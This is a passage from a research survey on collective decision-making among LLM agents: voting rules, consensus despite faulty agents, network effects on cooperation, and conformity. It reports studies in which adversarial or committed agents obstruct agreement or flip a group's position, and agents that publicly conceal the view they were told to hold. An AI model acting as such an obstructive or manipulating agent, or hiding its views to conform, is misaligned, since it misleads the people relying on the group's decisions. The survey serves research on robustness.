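Noothigattu and colleagues prove that the Borda count, a count of first choices and other common voting rules all accept the same outcome as a winner in their system, so the choice of rule hardly matters. This is consistent with Arrow's theorem because the system restricts which sets of rankings can occur. It assumes that each outcome has an average value to the population, and that people's rankings vary randomly around these averages. The outcome with the higher average therefore always wins a majority vote between two, so the votes cannot form a cycle.

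That assumption could hide a real conflict. If the public were split equally between the rankings of the three hospital agents, the combined model would give the policies equal averages, without showing that a majority objects to each one. The models of individuals are also likely to be rough, because each person made only about 14 comparisons on average.

### Rejecting an option that everyone prefers

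Szabo and Modgil (2025) prove in *Accounting for Context* that a broad class of methods for combining moral evaluations can violate the Pareto condition, which seems the hardest of Arrow's conditions to object to. These methods weight each moral theory by how much to trust it, and the weight can differ between options.

Their example is a small firefighting robot in a hospital during a military blockade. It can save either a store of scarce insulin in the left room or an unconscious patient in the right room. One moral theory always requires calculating the consequences. The other requires following a rule if it has one, and calculating only if it does not. The left room is the better choice under both theories, because the insulin could save many people.

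The theories start with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. The robot has too little computing power to predict consequences well, so it multiplies a theory's weight by 0.1 wherever the theory relies on such a prediction, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. For the left room, both theories rely on predictions, so their weights return to 0.6 and 0.4. For the right room, the second theory has a reliable rule about saving lives, so only the first loses weight.

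| | Left: weight | Left: score | Right: weight | Right: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always calculates** | 0.6 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 |
| **Follows rules first** | 0.4 | 4 | 0.87 | 3 |
| **Weighted average** | | **2.2** | | **2.61** |

The robot goes to the room on the right, although each theory scores the room on the left one point higher. If the weights were the same for both rooms, the left room would always win by one point.

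Szabo and Modgil identify this as a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in the parts of the data reverses when the parts are combined. The University of California, Berkeley once admitted a higher share of men than women overall, although most of its largest departments admitted a higher share of women. More women had applied to the departments that rejected most applicants, while more men had applied to departments with high admission rates. Similarly, in the robot's case, the right room gets most of its weight from the theory that gives high scores.

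Szabo and Modgil argue that the result is not a defect, because the robot has good reason to distrust the calculations behind the unanimous preference. But their method only partly accounts for this distrust, because rescaling restores the full weight of both evaluations of the left room even though they are unreliable. A group of agents could produce the same paradox if a coordinator weighted each agent by its expertise on each option. Researchers can test for it by counting how often the group rejects an option that every member scored higher than the one the group chose.

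### Agreement without a central counter

A vote also needs a trusted party to count it. Agents that belong to different companies may not have one, and must then agree by exchanging messages, even if some agents fail or deliberately obstruct the others. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, explain the classical result that, if every agent can message every other, a group can guarantee agreement despite *B* faulty members only if it has at least 3*B* + 1 agents in total. A group of four can therefore tolerate one faulty agent, and a group of 16 can tolerate five. Three agents cannot tolerate one, because an honest agent that hears conflicting accounts from the other two cannot tell which is faulty.

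The condition guarantees that a suitable algorithm exists, but LLM agents that decide for themselves what to send may not follow one. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested whether such agents can agree on a whole number from 0 to 50. Each agent starts with a random number and has no reason to prefer any number. In every round, each agent proposes a number with a short justification, sees the other proposals and votes on whether to stop. The run ends when two-thirds vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. It succeeds if all the honest agents hold the same number and one of them started with it.

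With no faulty agents, only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded. The rate was 46.6% for groups of four and 33.3% for groups of 16. Most failures were timeouts rather than agreement on an invalid number. The larger of the two models, Qwen3-14B, succeeded in 75.4% of runs when the prompt did not mention faulty agents, but in only 59.1% when the prompt included a warning that some agents might be faulty. The warning also roughly doubled the time to reach agreement. Adding faulty agents reduced success further, again mainly because groups reached no decision.

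A deadlock can have ethical consequences. If agents cannot agree whether to move a ventilator, it stays with the patient who has it, so the hospital follows the Keep policy without anyone choosing it.

Anand and Pappas ran a similar game with 15 honest agents, using the even smaller Llama-3.2-3B. In theory, this group can tolerate up to seven additional faulty agents, but it agreed in only 1 of 10 runs with two faulty agents and 3 of 10 with four. When a simple program discarded the highest and lowest proposals before each honest agent saw them, the group agreed in all 10 runs under each condition.

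Ten successes in ten runs are compatible with a true success rate of 74%. The faulty agents in this experiment also proposed extreme numbers, which are what the filter removes. In an ethical decision, the filter could also remove an honest objection. If four agents rate an action 5 or 6 out of 7 and a fifth rates it 2 because it noticed a victim the others missed, the filter would discard the most important rating.

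### Stronger models agree more often, but not always

Both experiments used models that are tiny by current standards. *AgentsNet* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025) tested larger models on a simpler task, in which 4 to 16 agents had to agree on either 0 or 1 by messaging their neighbours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded every time and Claude 3.5 Haiku 69% of the time. Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded 85% of the time in these groups but almost never with 100 agents. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, 2024) likewise found that models with better language ability can coordinate in larger groups.

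The most recent study, *Measuring Consensus in AI Agent Networks* (Gao, 2026), tested six models from the GPT-5.6 and Claude 5.5 families. Four agents each knew one fact about the coming week and estimated how many workers a business would need in each of three roles. After ten rounds, the group's decision was the median estimate for each role. A run succeeded if, for every role, the decision was within one worker of the correct answer and the agents' estimates were within one worker of each other.

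When the agents shared explanations along with their numbers, 91.7% of runs succeeded, compared with 3.3% when they shared only numbers. In a harder version, six agents had to notice that two facts described the same contract and that another contract had been cancelled. Even with explanations, only 38.3% of these runs succeeded. Claude Sonnet 5.5 succeeded in all 40 of its runs, but GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in only 5 of 40, so a strong model does not guarantee agreement.

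Gao's results are not directly comparable with those of Berdoz and colleagues, because Gao gave the agents a task with a correct answer and never asked them to agree. Neither Gao nor Grötschla and colleagues included faulty agents, so their results do not show whether stronger models can withstand such agents.

Groups that fail to agree may still make a decision. When agents shared explanations in Gao's harder task, the median was accurate in 30% of runs although the agents still disagreed. In one case in *Silo-Bench* (2026), a test of coordination in large groups, 49 of 50 agents gave the same answer. The benchmark counts this as a failure of consensus, but a majority vote would have produced a decision at once. If all the agents can trust an ordinary program to count their votes, using one avoids the deadlocks, although the designer still has to choose the voting rule.

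## How the pattern of connections affects cooperation

Agents in a large system often never take part in a common vote. Each one deals with a few others, and the outcome for the group comes from many small games. Two agents that share a link in the network are neighbours. Researchers mostly test these patterns:

- **Fully connected.** Every agent plays with every other, as on the shared online service.
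- **Grid.** Agents sit on the squares of a chessboard and play only with those next to them. The board wraps around at the edges, so everyone has the same number of neighbours, usually four or eight.
- **Random.** A computer draws the links by lot, so two neighbours of the same agent rarely know each other.
- **Small-world.** The researcher starts from an orderly network like a ring and redirects some links to random agents, which creates shortcuts.
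- **Hubs.** Most agents have a few links and a small number have very many, like airports. Researchers call this pattern scale-free.

### How clusters of cooperators survive

Suppose a cooperator gives up *c* units of payoff to provide each neighbour with a benefit *b*, while a defector provides nothing. In a fully connected group, defectors always earn more than cooperators, as they do when agents meet at random.

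On a grid, a cooperator can have mostly cooperators around it. With four neighbours, a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, agents earn the following:

| | Cooperating neighbours | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperator on the straight edge of a large cluster** | 3 | 5 |
| **Defector facing that edge** | 1 | 3 |
| **Cooperator at a corner of the cluster** | 2 | 2 |
| **Cooperator surrounded by defectors** | 0 | −4 |
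| **Defector surrounded by cooperators** | 4 | 12 |

If agents on a grid copy neighbours that earn more, a cluster of cooperators can grow along its straight edges but loses ground at its corners. A lone cooperator disappears quickly, and a lone defector inside the cluster spreads. *Models of cooperation based on the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Snowdrift game* (Doebeli and Hauert, 2005) reviews many simulations in which cooperators survive by forming clusters, although this happens only within a fairly small range of payoffs.

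### The benefit must exceed the cost times the number of neighbours

Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006), in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, worked out when this protection is enough. They put one cooperator at a random position in a population of defectors. At each step a random agent leaves, and its neighbours compete to fill the gap with a copy of themselves. Those that earn more have a better chance. In a population of *N* agents, the cooperator's strategy would take over with probability 1/*N* if payoffs made no difference. Selection favours cooperation if the probability is higher than that, which happens when

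*b*/*c* > *k*,

where *k* is the number of neighbours each agent has. With four neighbours, a ratio of 3 is too low and a ratio of 5 is high enough.

Ohtsuki and colleagues calculate that when a cooperator and a defector compete for the same gap, the cooperator has, on average, one more cooperating neighbour. It receives *b* more but loses *c* four times, so its lead is *b* − 4*c*. If *c* is 1, the lead is −1 when *b* is 3 and +1 when *b* is 5. The cooperator on the straight edge did well with a ratio of 3 because it had two more cooperating neighbours than the defector it faced, but random replacement soon makes a straight edge ragged.

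Under Ohtsuki and colleagues' rule, selection favours cooperation when its benefit-to-cost ratio exceeds *k*, the average number of neighbours per agent. The rule is an approximation for large populations in which each agent has few neighbours and payoffs only slightly affect which agents spread. It assumes that links never change and that each agent either always cooperates or always defects. In the team's simulations, with a million runs per setting, a ratio above *k* was necessary but not always sufficient, and the rule was slightly less accurate on networks with hubs.

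"Favours" is also a weak claim here. In a population of 100, a strategy that takes over in 1.2% of runs counts as favoured, even though it dies out in the other 98.8%.

Later work has adjusted the rule for less uniform systems. Allen, Lippner and Nowak (2019), in *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs*, replace *k* with an "effective" number of neighbours. According to *Dynamics of collective cooperation under personalised strategy updates*, the average number of neighbours is the right threshold only if all agents update equally often. The threshold falls if agents with many neighbours update less often than the rest, and rises if they update more often.

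### A different way of replacing agents removes the effect

Ohtsuki and colleagues repeated the analysis with two other ways for strategies to spread. In one, a random agent compares itself with its neighbours and may keep its own strategy. In the other, the process starts with success instead of a gap. The computer picks an agent from the whole population, with better odds for higher earners, and a copy of it replaces a random neighbour. With four neighbours, selection favours cooperation in these cases:

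| How strategies spread | Ratio needed | Ratio of 3 | Ratio of 5 | Ratio of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Neighbours compete for a gap** | Above 4 | No | Yes | Yes |
| **An agent imitates a neighbour or keeps its strategy** | Above 6 | No | No | Yes |
| **A successful agent replaces a random neighbour** | None is enough | No | No | No |

Under the last rule, the agents that matter are a neighbouring cooperator and defector. The cooperator has one more cooperator among its other neighbours than the defector does, but the defector has the cooperator itself as a neighbour. Both therefore receive the same help, and only the cooperator gives up some of its own payoff to help others.

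The choice among the three rules can determine whether cooperation spreads on a network, even though all three lead to almost the same result in a fully connected group.

The payoffs matter in a similar way. Ohtsuki and colleagues extend their analysis to any two-player game. With *T*, *R*, *P* and *S* as before, four neighbours each and competition for gaps, selection favours cooperation if

25*R* + 23*S* > 13*T* + 35*P*.

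With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the left side is 75 and the right side is 100, so a grid does not favour cooperation in the version of the prisoner's dilemma that most tests of LLM agents use. By the general formula, these payoffs favour cooperation only if each agent has two neighbours (*k* = 2), as on a ring.

### Where a grid makes cooperation harder

The snowdrift game is another form of Chicken, in which a snowdrift blocks two drivers. Both benefit if either clears the road, and they share the work if both shovel. If a clear road is worth 3 points to each driver and clearing it takes 2 points of effort in total, each driver gets 2 when both shovel. If only one shovels, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 3. If neither shovels, both get 0.

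When drivers meet at random and strategies with higher payoffs spread, the share that shovels settles at 1 − *c*/(2*b* − *c*), which is half of them here. In simulations on EvoLudo, Hauert's website about evolutionary games, placing the drivers on a grid lowers that share, even though the game favours cooperators more than the prisoner's dilemma does. If the cost is high enough, cooperators die out. Because an agent does better by differing from its neighbours, defectors spread into clusters of cooperators until only thin strands remain, which offer little protection. The result holds on square, triangular and hexagonal grids, and whether agents update together or one at a time.

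Modeling ethics as concern for others may change how a grid affects cooperation. Adding a moderate concern for the other player to the payoffs turns the usual prisoner's dilemma into Chicken, where arranging agents on a grid may hinder cooperation instead of helping it.

### People on a grid and on a network with hubs

All these models assume that successful strategies spread. In *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010) tested whether people copy successful neighbours by having 169 volunteers play a prisoner's dilemma on a grid, each with eight neighbours. Simulated agents that copied their highest-earning neighbour ended up with either no cooperation or almost complete cooperation. Cooperation among the volunteers settled at around 20%, about the same as when the researchers gave them new neighbours every round. The volunteers copied their most successful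 neighbour no more often than would be expected by chance.

In *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012), Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues ran a much larger experiment with 1,229 Spanish students. They placed 625 on a grid with four neighbours each and 604 on a network with hubs, where students had between 2 and 16 neighbours. In every round, each student chose to cooperate or defect, and that choice applied to all their neighbours. With each neighbour, a student earned 7 if both cooperated, 10 for defecting against a cooperator, and 0 if the neighbour defected.

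Cooperation fell from about 60% to about 30% on both networks, with nearly identical curves, although in theory it had a good chance. With these payoffs, the formula for four neighbours favours cooperation by 175 to 130, and earlier simulations had found that hubs help even more. However, *Participation costs dismiss the advantage of heterogeneous networks in evolution of cooperation* finds that the advantage of hubs disappears if players lose a lot of payoff by taking part in each game.

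The students' choices suggest why. They were more likely to cooperate if they had cooperated in the previous round and many of their neighbours had too. After defecting, they paid little attention to how many neighbours cooperated. They could see their neighbours' earnings on the screen, but these made no difference to their choices. If players don't copy high earners, a cluster of cooperators cannot grow because of its higher payoffs. *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012) had already modelled this kind of behaviour and predicted the same level of cooperation on very different networks and in a fully mixed population.

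Experiments with people have had mixed results. Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014), in *Static Network Structure Can Stabilize Human Cooperation*, found that cooperation stayed high on fixed networks when *b*/*c* was greater than *k*, and declined when it was not or when they reshuffled the players. A low ratio might explain why some earlier experiments found no effect, but it is a less convincing explanation for the students on the grid, whose payoffs passed the more general test. Suri and Watts (2011), in *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, had groups of 24 play a public goods game on five networks, from separate cliques to random links, and found no significant difference in average contributions.

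People's freedom to change their links may matter more than the pattern of those links. Rand, Arbesman and Christakis (2011) found in *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans* that cooperation stayed high when players could change their links often, because they dropped defectors and sought out cooperators. Cooperation broke down when players could change their links only rarely.

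### LLM agents with assigned personalities

*NetworkGames* (Qiu, 2025) put 50 LLM agents on different networks and had each play 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with every neighbour, using the usual payoffs. Most tests used Llama-3.2-3B, a very small model. Each agent had one of the 16 personality types from the Myers-Briggs test, a popular questionnaire. Before choosing, an agent saw the neighbour's type, their past games and the share of its own neighbours that had cooperated in the last round. Agents did not copy or replace each other.

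The table gives the percentage of links on which both agents cooperated. Each run had a different random assignment of links and personalities.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Four neighbours each** | 47.8 | 64.6 | 52.1 |
| **Small-world, 10% of links redirected** | 45.6 | 62.7 | 51.0 |
| **Small-world, 50% of links redirected** | 36.7 | 58.1 | 47.8 |
| **Hubs** | 42.0 | 54.5 | 45.5 |

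Cooperation was highest every time on the network where each agent had four neighbours, and it was always lower with more shortcuts. But the networks with the most and least cooperation differed by at most 11 points, while a new random assignment changed the result on a single network by 12 to 21 points. The choice of model had an even larger effect. With Gemma 3, cooperation was between 13% and 18% and was highest on the network with hubs. With Qwen 2.5, it was 5% or 6% on every network.

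Qiu suggests that shortcuts let defectors break into tightly knit clusters. The networks' measurements don't support this well. Clustering, or how often an agent's neighbours are connected to each other, was 0.09 on the network with the most cooperation and 0.34 on the small-world network that came second. If the difference in cooperation is real, something other than tight clusters must have helped the first network.

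Personality had a much stronger effect than the network. When agents played in pairs, personality types described as guided by feelings cooperated 76% of the time, and those described as guided by logic 22%. Qiu then gave the five best-connected agents in the hub network the same type. The cooperation rate was 67.5% when that type was cooperative and 28.0% when it tended to defect, compared with 43.8% when types were random. Cooperative hubs raised cooperation by 24 percentage points in this run, but by 14 and 6 points in two repeat runs.

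Some of this is arithmetic, because hubs play many of the games counted in the rate. The rest could come from neighbours reacting to the hubs. Agents did use information about their neighbours, since hiding the share who cooperated lowered cooperation from about 45% to about 25%.

### One sentence about where to start

*Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (He, Kuhlman and Deng, 2026) compares the effect of the network with that of the prompt. Sixteen agents running gpt-oss-120b searched a hidden landscape for the point with the highest payoff, which was always 100. In each of 15 rounds, every agent picked a point on a 101-by-101 map and saw what its three neighbours had picked and earned. The researchers used eight networks, which differed in the average number of steps between two agents (from 2.20 to 3.87), and ran 480 games with each prompt.

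With the original prompt, the agents picked the exact centre of the map in 7,677 of 7,680 first moves, so sixteen agents learned no more from the first round than one would have. Adding a sentence that told them to choose their first point at random raised the average payoff by 9.44 points, whereas the eight networks differed by less than 3 points.

The sentence also changed whether the network affected earnings. With random starts, groups on networks with shorter paths earned significantly more, with a difference of about 2.3 points between the shortest and longest paths. With the original prompt, the network had no significant effect, so a team that tested only that prompt might have wrongly concluded that LLM agents are insensitive to the network. By the last round, the network made no significant difference with either prompt, because the agents had gathered in the same area.

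This is a search task rather than a moral dilemma, because no agent gains at another's expense and a good discovery helps everyone who hears about it. The result concerns how quickly information spreads and may not hold in games where agents are tempted to exploit each other. Every agent had three neighbours, so the experiment also could not test the effect of hubs or of the number of neighbours, which is the quantity in Ohtsuki and colleagues' rule. Still, the experiment is a good reason to vary the prompt before crediting a result to the network.

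### When to model the real network

A fully connected test is appropriate when every agent affects every other, as on the shared service. It is also a reasonable start when agents have fixed strategies and respond mainly to how many others cooperate, and the tester only needs the average level of cooperation. The students behaved this way. But LLM agents may react to their neighbours differently, so the tester should check by running some games on the real network, with several random starts. If the results differ less between networks than between starts, the fully connected test is enough.

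Tests need to use the real network when users replace poor performers with nearby agents that do well. In that case, a fully connected model will make cooperation look hopeless in a prisoner's dilemma, even where clusters could protect it, and can make it look too easy in a snowdrift game. The test also has to model how replacement happens. If this is unknown, the test should cover all three of the rules above, and a result that appears under only one of them is not safe to rely on. If agents can drop partners, the test should also let the network change, because a fixed network leaves out the threat of losing partners, which kept people cooperating.

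Testing on the real network also matters when a few agents, such as coordinators that assign work to others, have most of the links. Testers can put the least cooperative model they expect to deploy in those positions and see how far the damage spreads. An average result would hide part of that damage. If helping requires giving up the same payoff on every link, a cooperator with 16 neighbours gives up eight times as much as one with two. A fully connected test cannot detect that unfairness because every agent has the same number of links.

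## How conformity can flip a group's shared position

An agent may support a position only because most of the others do, even if it gains nothing by agreeing and hears no argument. This differs from the small debating groups, whose verdicts shifted during discussion. If every agent behaves this way, a group can hold a position that most of its members would not choose alone. A test must therefore measure both the group's position and how stable it is.

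### A model with two forces

Suppose a large group chooses between options A and B. Let *m* be the share who support A minus the share who support B, so *m* is 1 if everyone supports A, −1 if everyone supports B and 0 if the group is evenly split. From time to time, an agent looks at the group and chooses again. It picks A with probability

½[1 + tanh(*h* + *Jm*)].

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1 and passes through 0 at 0. The number *h* is the agent's own leaning, which is positive if it favours A, and *J* is the pull of the others. The group stops changing, on average, when its members' choices reproduce the split they are responding to:

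*m* = tanh(*h* + *Jm*).

Physicists use the same equation for magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with the rest.

When *J* = 1.5 and the agents have no leaning, an even split solves the equation but does not last. If chance moves *m* to 0.1, the agents respond with an average of tanh(0.15), or about 0.15, so the lead grows until *m* is near 0.86 and 93% of the group supports A. The group could equally have settled near −0.86, with 93% supporting B. If *J* were 1 or less, small leads would shrink and neither majority could sustain itself.

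In the next case, every agent has the same leaning towards A. The table shows how often an agent would choose A when the others are evenly split, and which majorities can sustain themselves.

| Leaning *h* | Chooses A when others are split | Stable majority for A | Stable majority for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 50% | 93% | 93% |
| **0.1** | 55% | 95% | 90% |
| **0.2** | 60% | 96% | 82% |
| **0.25** | 62% | 96% | None |

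With a leaning of 0.1, every agent favours A, yet 90% of the group can keep supporting B. This majority disappears when the leaning is strong enough that the curve only just touches the line, which happens where the curve's slope, *J*(1 − *m*²), equals 1. For *J* = 1.5, this gives *m* = −0.577, and substituting this into the equation gives *h* = 0.21. The majority for B therefore survives any leaning towards A weaker than about 0.21.

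### Why removing the cause may not restore the old position

Suppose the group leans towards A by 0.1 and 95% of it supports A. Outside pressure then changes the leaning to −0.25. The majority for A can no longer sustain itself, so the group moves to B. When the pressure ends, the leaning returns to 0.1, but the group stays at 90% for B. It would return to A only if the leaning rose above 0.21, or if something cut B's support below about 60%. This dependence on history is called hysteresis. It doesn't require any agent to remember the pressure, because each one responds to the majority the pressure created.

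The same thing can happen when a committed minority joins the group. These agents never change their position, and the others count them when they look at the group. With *J* = 1.5 and no leaning, an opposing majority flips to their position once there is about one committed agent for every ten ordinary ones. This tipping point measures the group's margin of safety. In a small group, chance alone can eventually end an unwanted majority, so such a majority may last a long time without being permanent.

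### One hundred pairs of opinions

*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) tested whether LLM agents behave like this. The study used nine models, including GPT-5 mini, and 100 pairs of opposing opinions. Most were political or social, such as rehabilitative versus punitive justice, and a few were trivial, such as cats versus dogs. In the main experiments, each group consisted of 50 copies of one model, and each copy supported one of the two opinions. At every step, a randomly chosen agent saw a shuffled list of the other agents' opinions under random names, then stated which opinion it supported. The agent had no payoff, no memory of earlier steps and no reminder of its own current opinion.

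The formula above fitted the agents' choices well for almost every model and pair, although De Marzo and colleagues write it in a slightly different form. For example, groups of Gemma 3 27B agents that started evenly split between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification" always settled on self-identification. When 70% of the agents started with biological sex classification, some groups kept that majority and others reversed it. When 90% did, virtually every group kept it. When the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels, groups of the same model settled on renewable energy from every starting point.

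The fitted values predict which pairs allow a majority to last against the model's own leaning. These make up more than 60% of pairs for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for the Gemini model and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. To check the prediction, the team picked 20 pairs per model and ran each ten times, starting with 95% of agents on the side the model leaned against. The predicted boundary correctly separated the pairs where that majority lasted from those where the group returned to the side the model favored.

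The team then added committed agents and later withdrew them. When 35 committed agents who supported biological sex classification joined a group of 50, the group switched to that position and kept it after they left. On the choice between renewable and non-renewable energy, the group returned to its old position even after 225 committed agents had been added and withdrawn. The team also ran simulations in which it raised and lowered the number of committed agents in small steps. The measured tipping points were close to the theoretical ones, and for some pairs they were below 10%.

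De Marzo and colleagues call a group misaligned when it holds the opposite position to the one it reaches from an even split. The term doesn't imply that either position is right, and people disagree deeply about many of the pairs. The team also inferred each model's leaning from choices it made when shown a list of peers. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a group's position depends on its history, but weaker evidence that the agents would have answered differently if questioned alone.

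### Conventions that a minority can overturn

Both this study and the network study below follow an earlier experiment on conventions. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), 24 agents played a naming game. At each step, two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter from a list. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Agents remembered their last five games, but the prompt did not mention a wider group. Unlike the opinion experiment, this game rewarded agreement, though only between two players at a time.

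Groups of all four models settled on a single letter, and they settled on some letters more often than others, even when agents had shown no preference for them at first. With only the letters Q and M available, Llama 3.1 70B chose M 50.8% of the time in its first game and 48.7% in its second, which is consistent with no preference. In its third game, it chose M 56.3% of the time because it responded differently to mirror-image records of the first two games. After playing M against Q and then Q against M, it chose M 84.8% of the time. When those games came in the opposite order, it chose Q only 45.1% of the time. Testing only agents with no history would have missed this bias.

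Flint Ashery and colleagues then added committed agents to groups that had already agreed. The share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on whether the group had agreed on the letter it tended to favour. An earlier experiment with people found a threshold of 25%. Llama 3.1 groups sometimes dropped the less favoured letter without any committed agents.

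Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected that the models may recognise the game from their training data and reproduce its known result. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues answer that a model doing this would keep a settled convention rather than abandon it for a minority's alternative. This is a good argument that the models were not reproducing a memorised outcome, but they may still have learned from their training to repeat a success and switch after a failure, which they did almost every time. This matters less for a test of stability, because deployed copies would have the same habit.

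### The critical share depends on position

In these experiments, any agent could meet or observe any other. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026), Passaro, Flint and colleagues ran the naming game on networks of up to 100,000 agents. Because querying live models at that scale would have cost too much, they used tables from *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025), which give the probability that a model picks each word after every possible record of five games. The tables cover four models (Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4) and eleven word pairs, such as "he" and "she".

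To measure stability, Passaro and colleagues start with 10,000 agents whose memories contain only successful games with one word. They then permanently commit some agents to the other word and run the simulation 200 times. They estimate, to within one percentage point, the critical share, which is the smallest share of committed agents that flips the group in at least half of the runs.

On a network with hubs, the median critical share depended heavily on where the committed agents were. The last column below estimates how many of the game's turns those agents take, assuming every link is equally likely to be used.

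| Position of committed agents | Median critical share | Approximate share of turns |
|---|---|---|
| **Best-connected agents** | 3% | 16% |
| **Random agents** | 16% | 16% |
| **Least-connected agents** | 35% | 17% |

The best-connected 2.5% of agents have about 55 links each, compared with an average of 8.6, so they take part in far more games. Accounting for this almost eliminates the difference. On a network where links are spread more evenly, the medians were 6%, 13% and 15% of agents, and a similar estimate gives about 13% of turns in all three cases. A tester should therefore count how often others encounter a position, as well as how many agents hold it. De Marzo and colleagues similarly note that agents respond to the majority opinion they see, which may differ from the real one if some agents post more than others.

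Individual cases varied widely around these medians. In 15 cases, all with Llama, the starting convention collapsed with no committed agents. In seven others, it collapsed only when every agent was committed.

The network's shape had a less consistent effect. The table shows the median critical share of committed agents needed to overturn the word that each model's groups favour, when those agents are placed at random.

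| Model | Four neighbours each | Fully connected |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 12% | 17% |
| **Phi-4** | 13% | 29% |
| **QwQ-32B** | 42% | 44% |
| **Llama 3.1 70B** | 31% | 24% |

Testing agents in a fully connected network would overstate how stable Phi-4's conventions are and understate how stable Llama's are. In a few cases, the network's structure also changed which convention the group adopted. Large, fully connected groups of GPT-4o agents always settled on "she", while groups in which each agent had four neighbours usually settled on "he".

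### Resisting wrong peers also means resisting right ones

A developer could try to make a group more stable by telling its agents to stand firm. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) measured the drawbacks of this approach. They asked 23 open-weight models factual questions, first alone and then after reading that several peers agreed on a different answer. The peers' answers were scripted, sometimes to contradict a correct answer from the model and sometimes to correct a wrong one.

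| Questions | Keeps its right answer against wrong peers | Adopts the right answer from correct peers |
|---|---|---|
| **Broad knowledge** | 74.9% | 59.6% |
| **Hard science** | 41.1% | 70.0% |
| **Short factual recall** | 17.8% | 94.3% |

For comparison, people in Solomon Asch's 1951 experiments gave in on about 32% of the trials in which a unanimous group was wrong, according to *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026). The models gave in more often when they were less able to check the answer themselves, which is when following a unanimous group can be sensible.

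Every instruction that made models significantly better at resisting wrong peers also made them worse at learning from right ones. With Reflection, the strongest published method, models kept 7.9 percentage points more of their right answers on the broad-knowledge questions, but accepted 15.3 points fewer corrections. Reflection therefore improves accuracy only if a right model faces a wrong group at least about twice as often as a wrong model faces a right group. Hussain and Nielbo's own instruction, which told models to decide purely on the merits, had the same problem.

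The one exception was asking the model to reason before answering, and only in subjects such as mathematics and physics, where it could often work out the answer. In those subjects, it kept 7.2 points more of its right answers and accepted 9.6 points more corrections. Reasoning made no significant difference to either measure in subjects that depend on recall. Hussain and Nielbo did not test moral questions, but an instruction to stand firm may well also make agents reject good objections where there is no agreed answer to check. Testers should give a group of agents both good and bad objections, because a group that never changes its position would pass a test that measures only stability.

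### Do short prompts without memory exaggerate conformity?

De Marzo and colleagues' prompt gives an agent little basis for choosing an opinion except the majority. The agent isn't told its own previous opinion or the other agents' reasons, and it must answer at once. The team tried five wordings, and the agents followed the majority under all of them, although some pairs of opinions switched between stable and unstable. But every wording used the same list of opinions and demanded an immediate answer, so this check cannot show how memory or reasoning would change the results.

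In *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, Dhayalkar (2026) reminded agents of their own position. Each of eight small models saw a chat in which it had already estimated how likely a claim was to be true, then read another agent's estimate and revised its own. Dhayalkar used the measured responses to simulate 10,000 agents for 30 rounds. Fixing 10% of the agents at a high estimate moved the group's average by at most 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it often prevented agreement. With one Qwen model, the share of runs that reached consensus fell from 90.7% to 16.7%.

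This is some evidence that agents with a stated position are harder to capture, but it does not contradict the other studies. Dhayalkar tested committed shares only up to 10%, which is below many of the tipping points that Passaro and colleagues found. The measure of consensus may also explain part of the drop, because it requires the estimates to have a standard deviation below 0.12. If the measure includes the committed agents, who stay at 0.95, the group does not count as reaching consensus whenever the others average less than about 0.55, even if those others agree exactly. Dhayalkar also found that the network explained almost none of the variation in the final average, perhaps because these models drift towards or away from a claim regardless of whom they hear from.

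Reasoning before answering may also reduce conformity. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, had agents choose four of 48 new songs by title, read the lyrics and decide which to recommend. Some groups could see how many earlier agents had recommended each song. These counts shifted recommendations away from those agents made independently, and the shift was about two to three times as large for models without reasoning as for reasoning models. Models with higher general ability scores also followed the crowd less. De Marzo and colleagues had expected more capable models to conform more, because larger models in the same family tended to follow the majority more, but they had turned reasoning off or kept it to a minimum. Their results may therefore overstate conformity in agents that reason at length.

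However, reasoning did not reliably move the LLM groups back toward independent taste, and the average change was close to zero when the most recommended songs were at the top of the list. In a similar experiment with people, later choices moved closer to independent taste in 15 of 16 groups, but the comparison is loose because the people listened to music and chose what to download.

Agents can also conform when they have a clear position and a full record of the conversation. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026), 16 of 20 agents were told to privately oppose a policy, such as a compulsory return to the office. Depending on the model, 64% to 94% of these agents did not openly oppose it in the group discussion. They were also told that they wanted to fit in and that others seemed to agree, but without those hints the figure was still 52% to 92%. When one participant openly objected,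 opposition rose sharply in fewer than half of the scenarios for every model. The scoring counts a neutral remark as conformity, so some of these agents may have been hedging rather than supporting the policy. Even so, a longer prompt does not guarantee that agents will say what they were told to believe.

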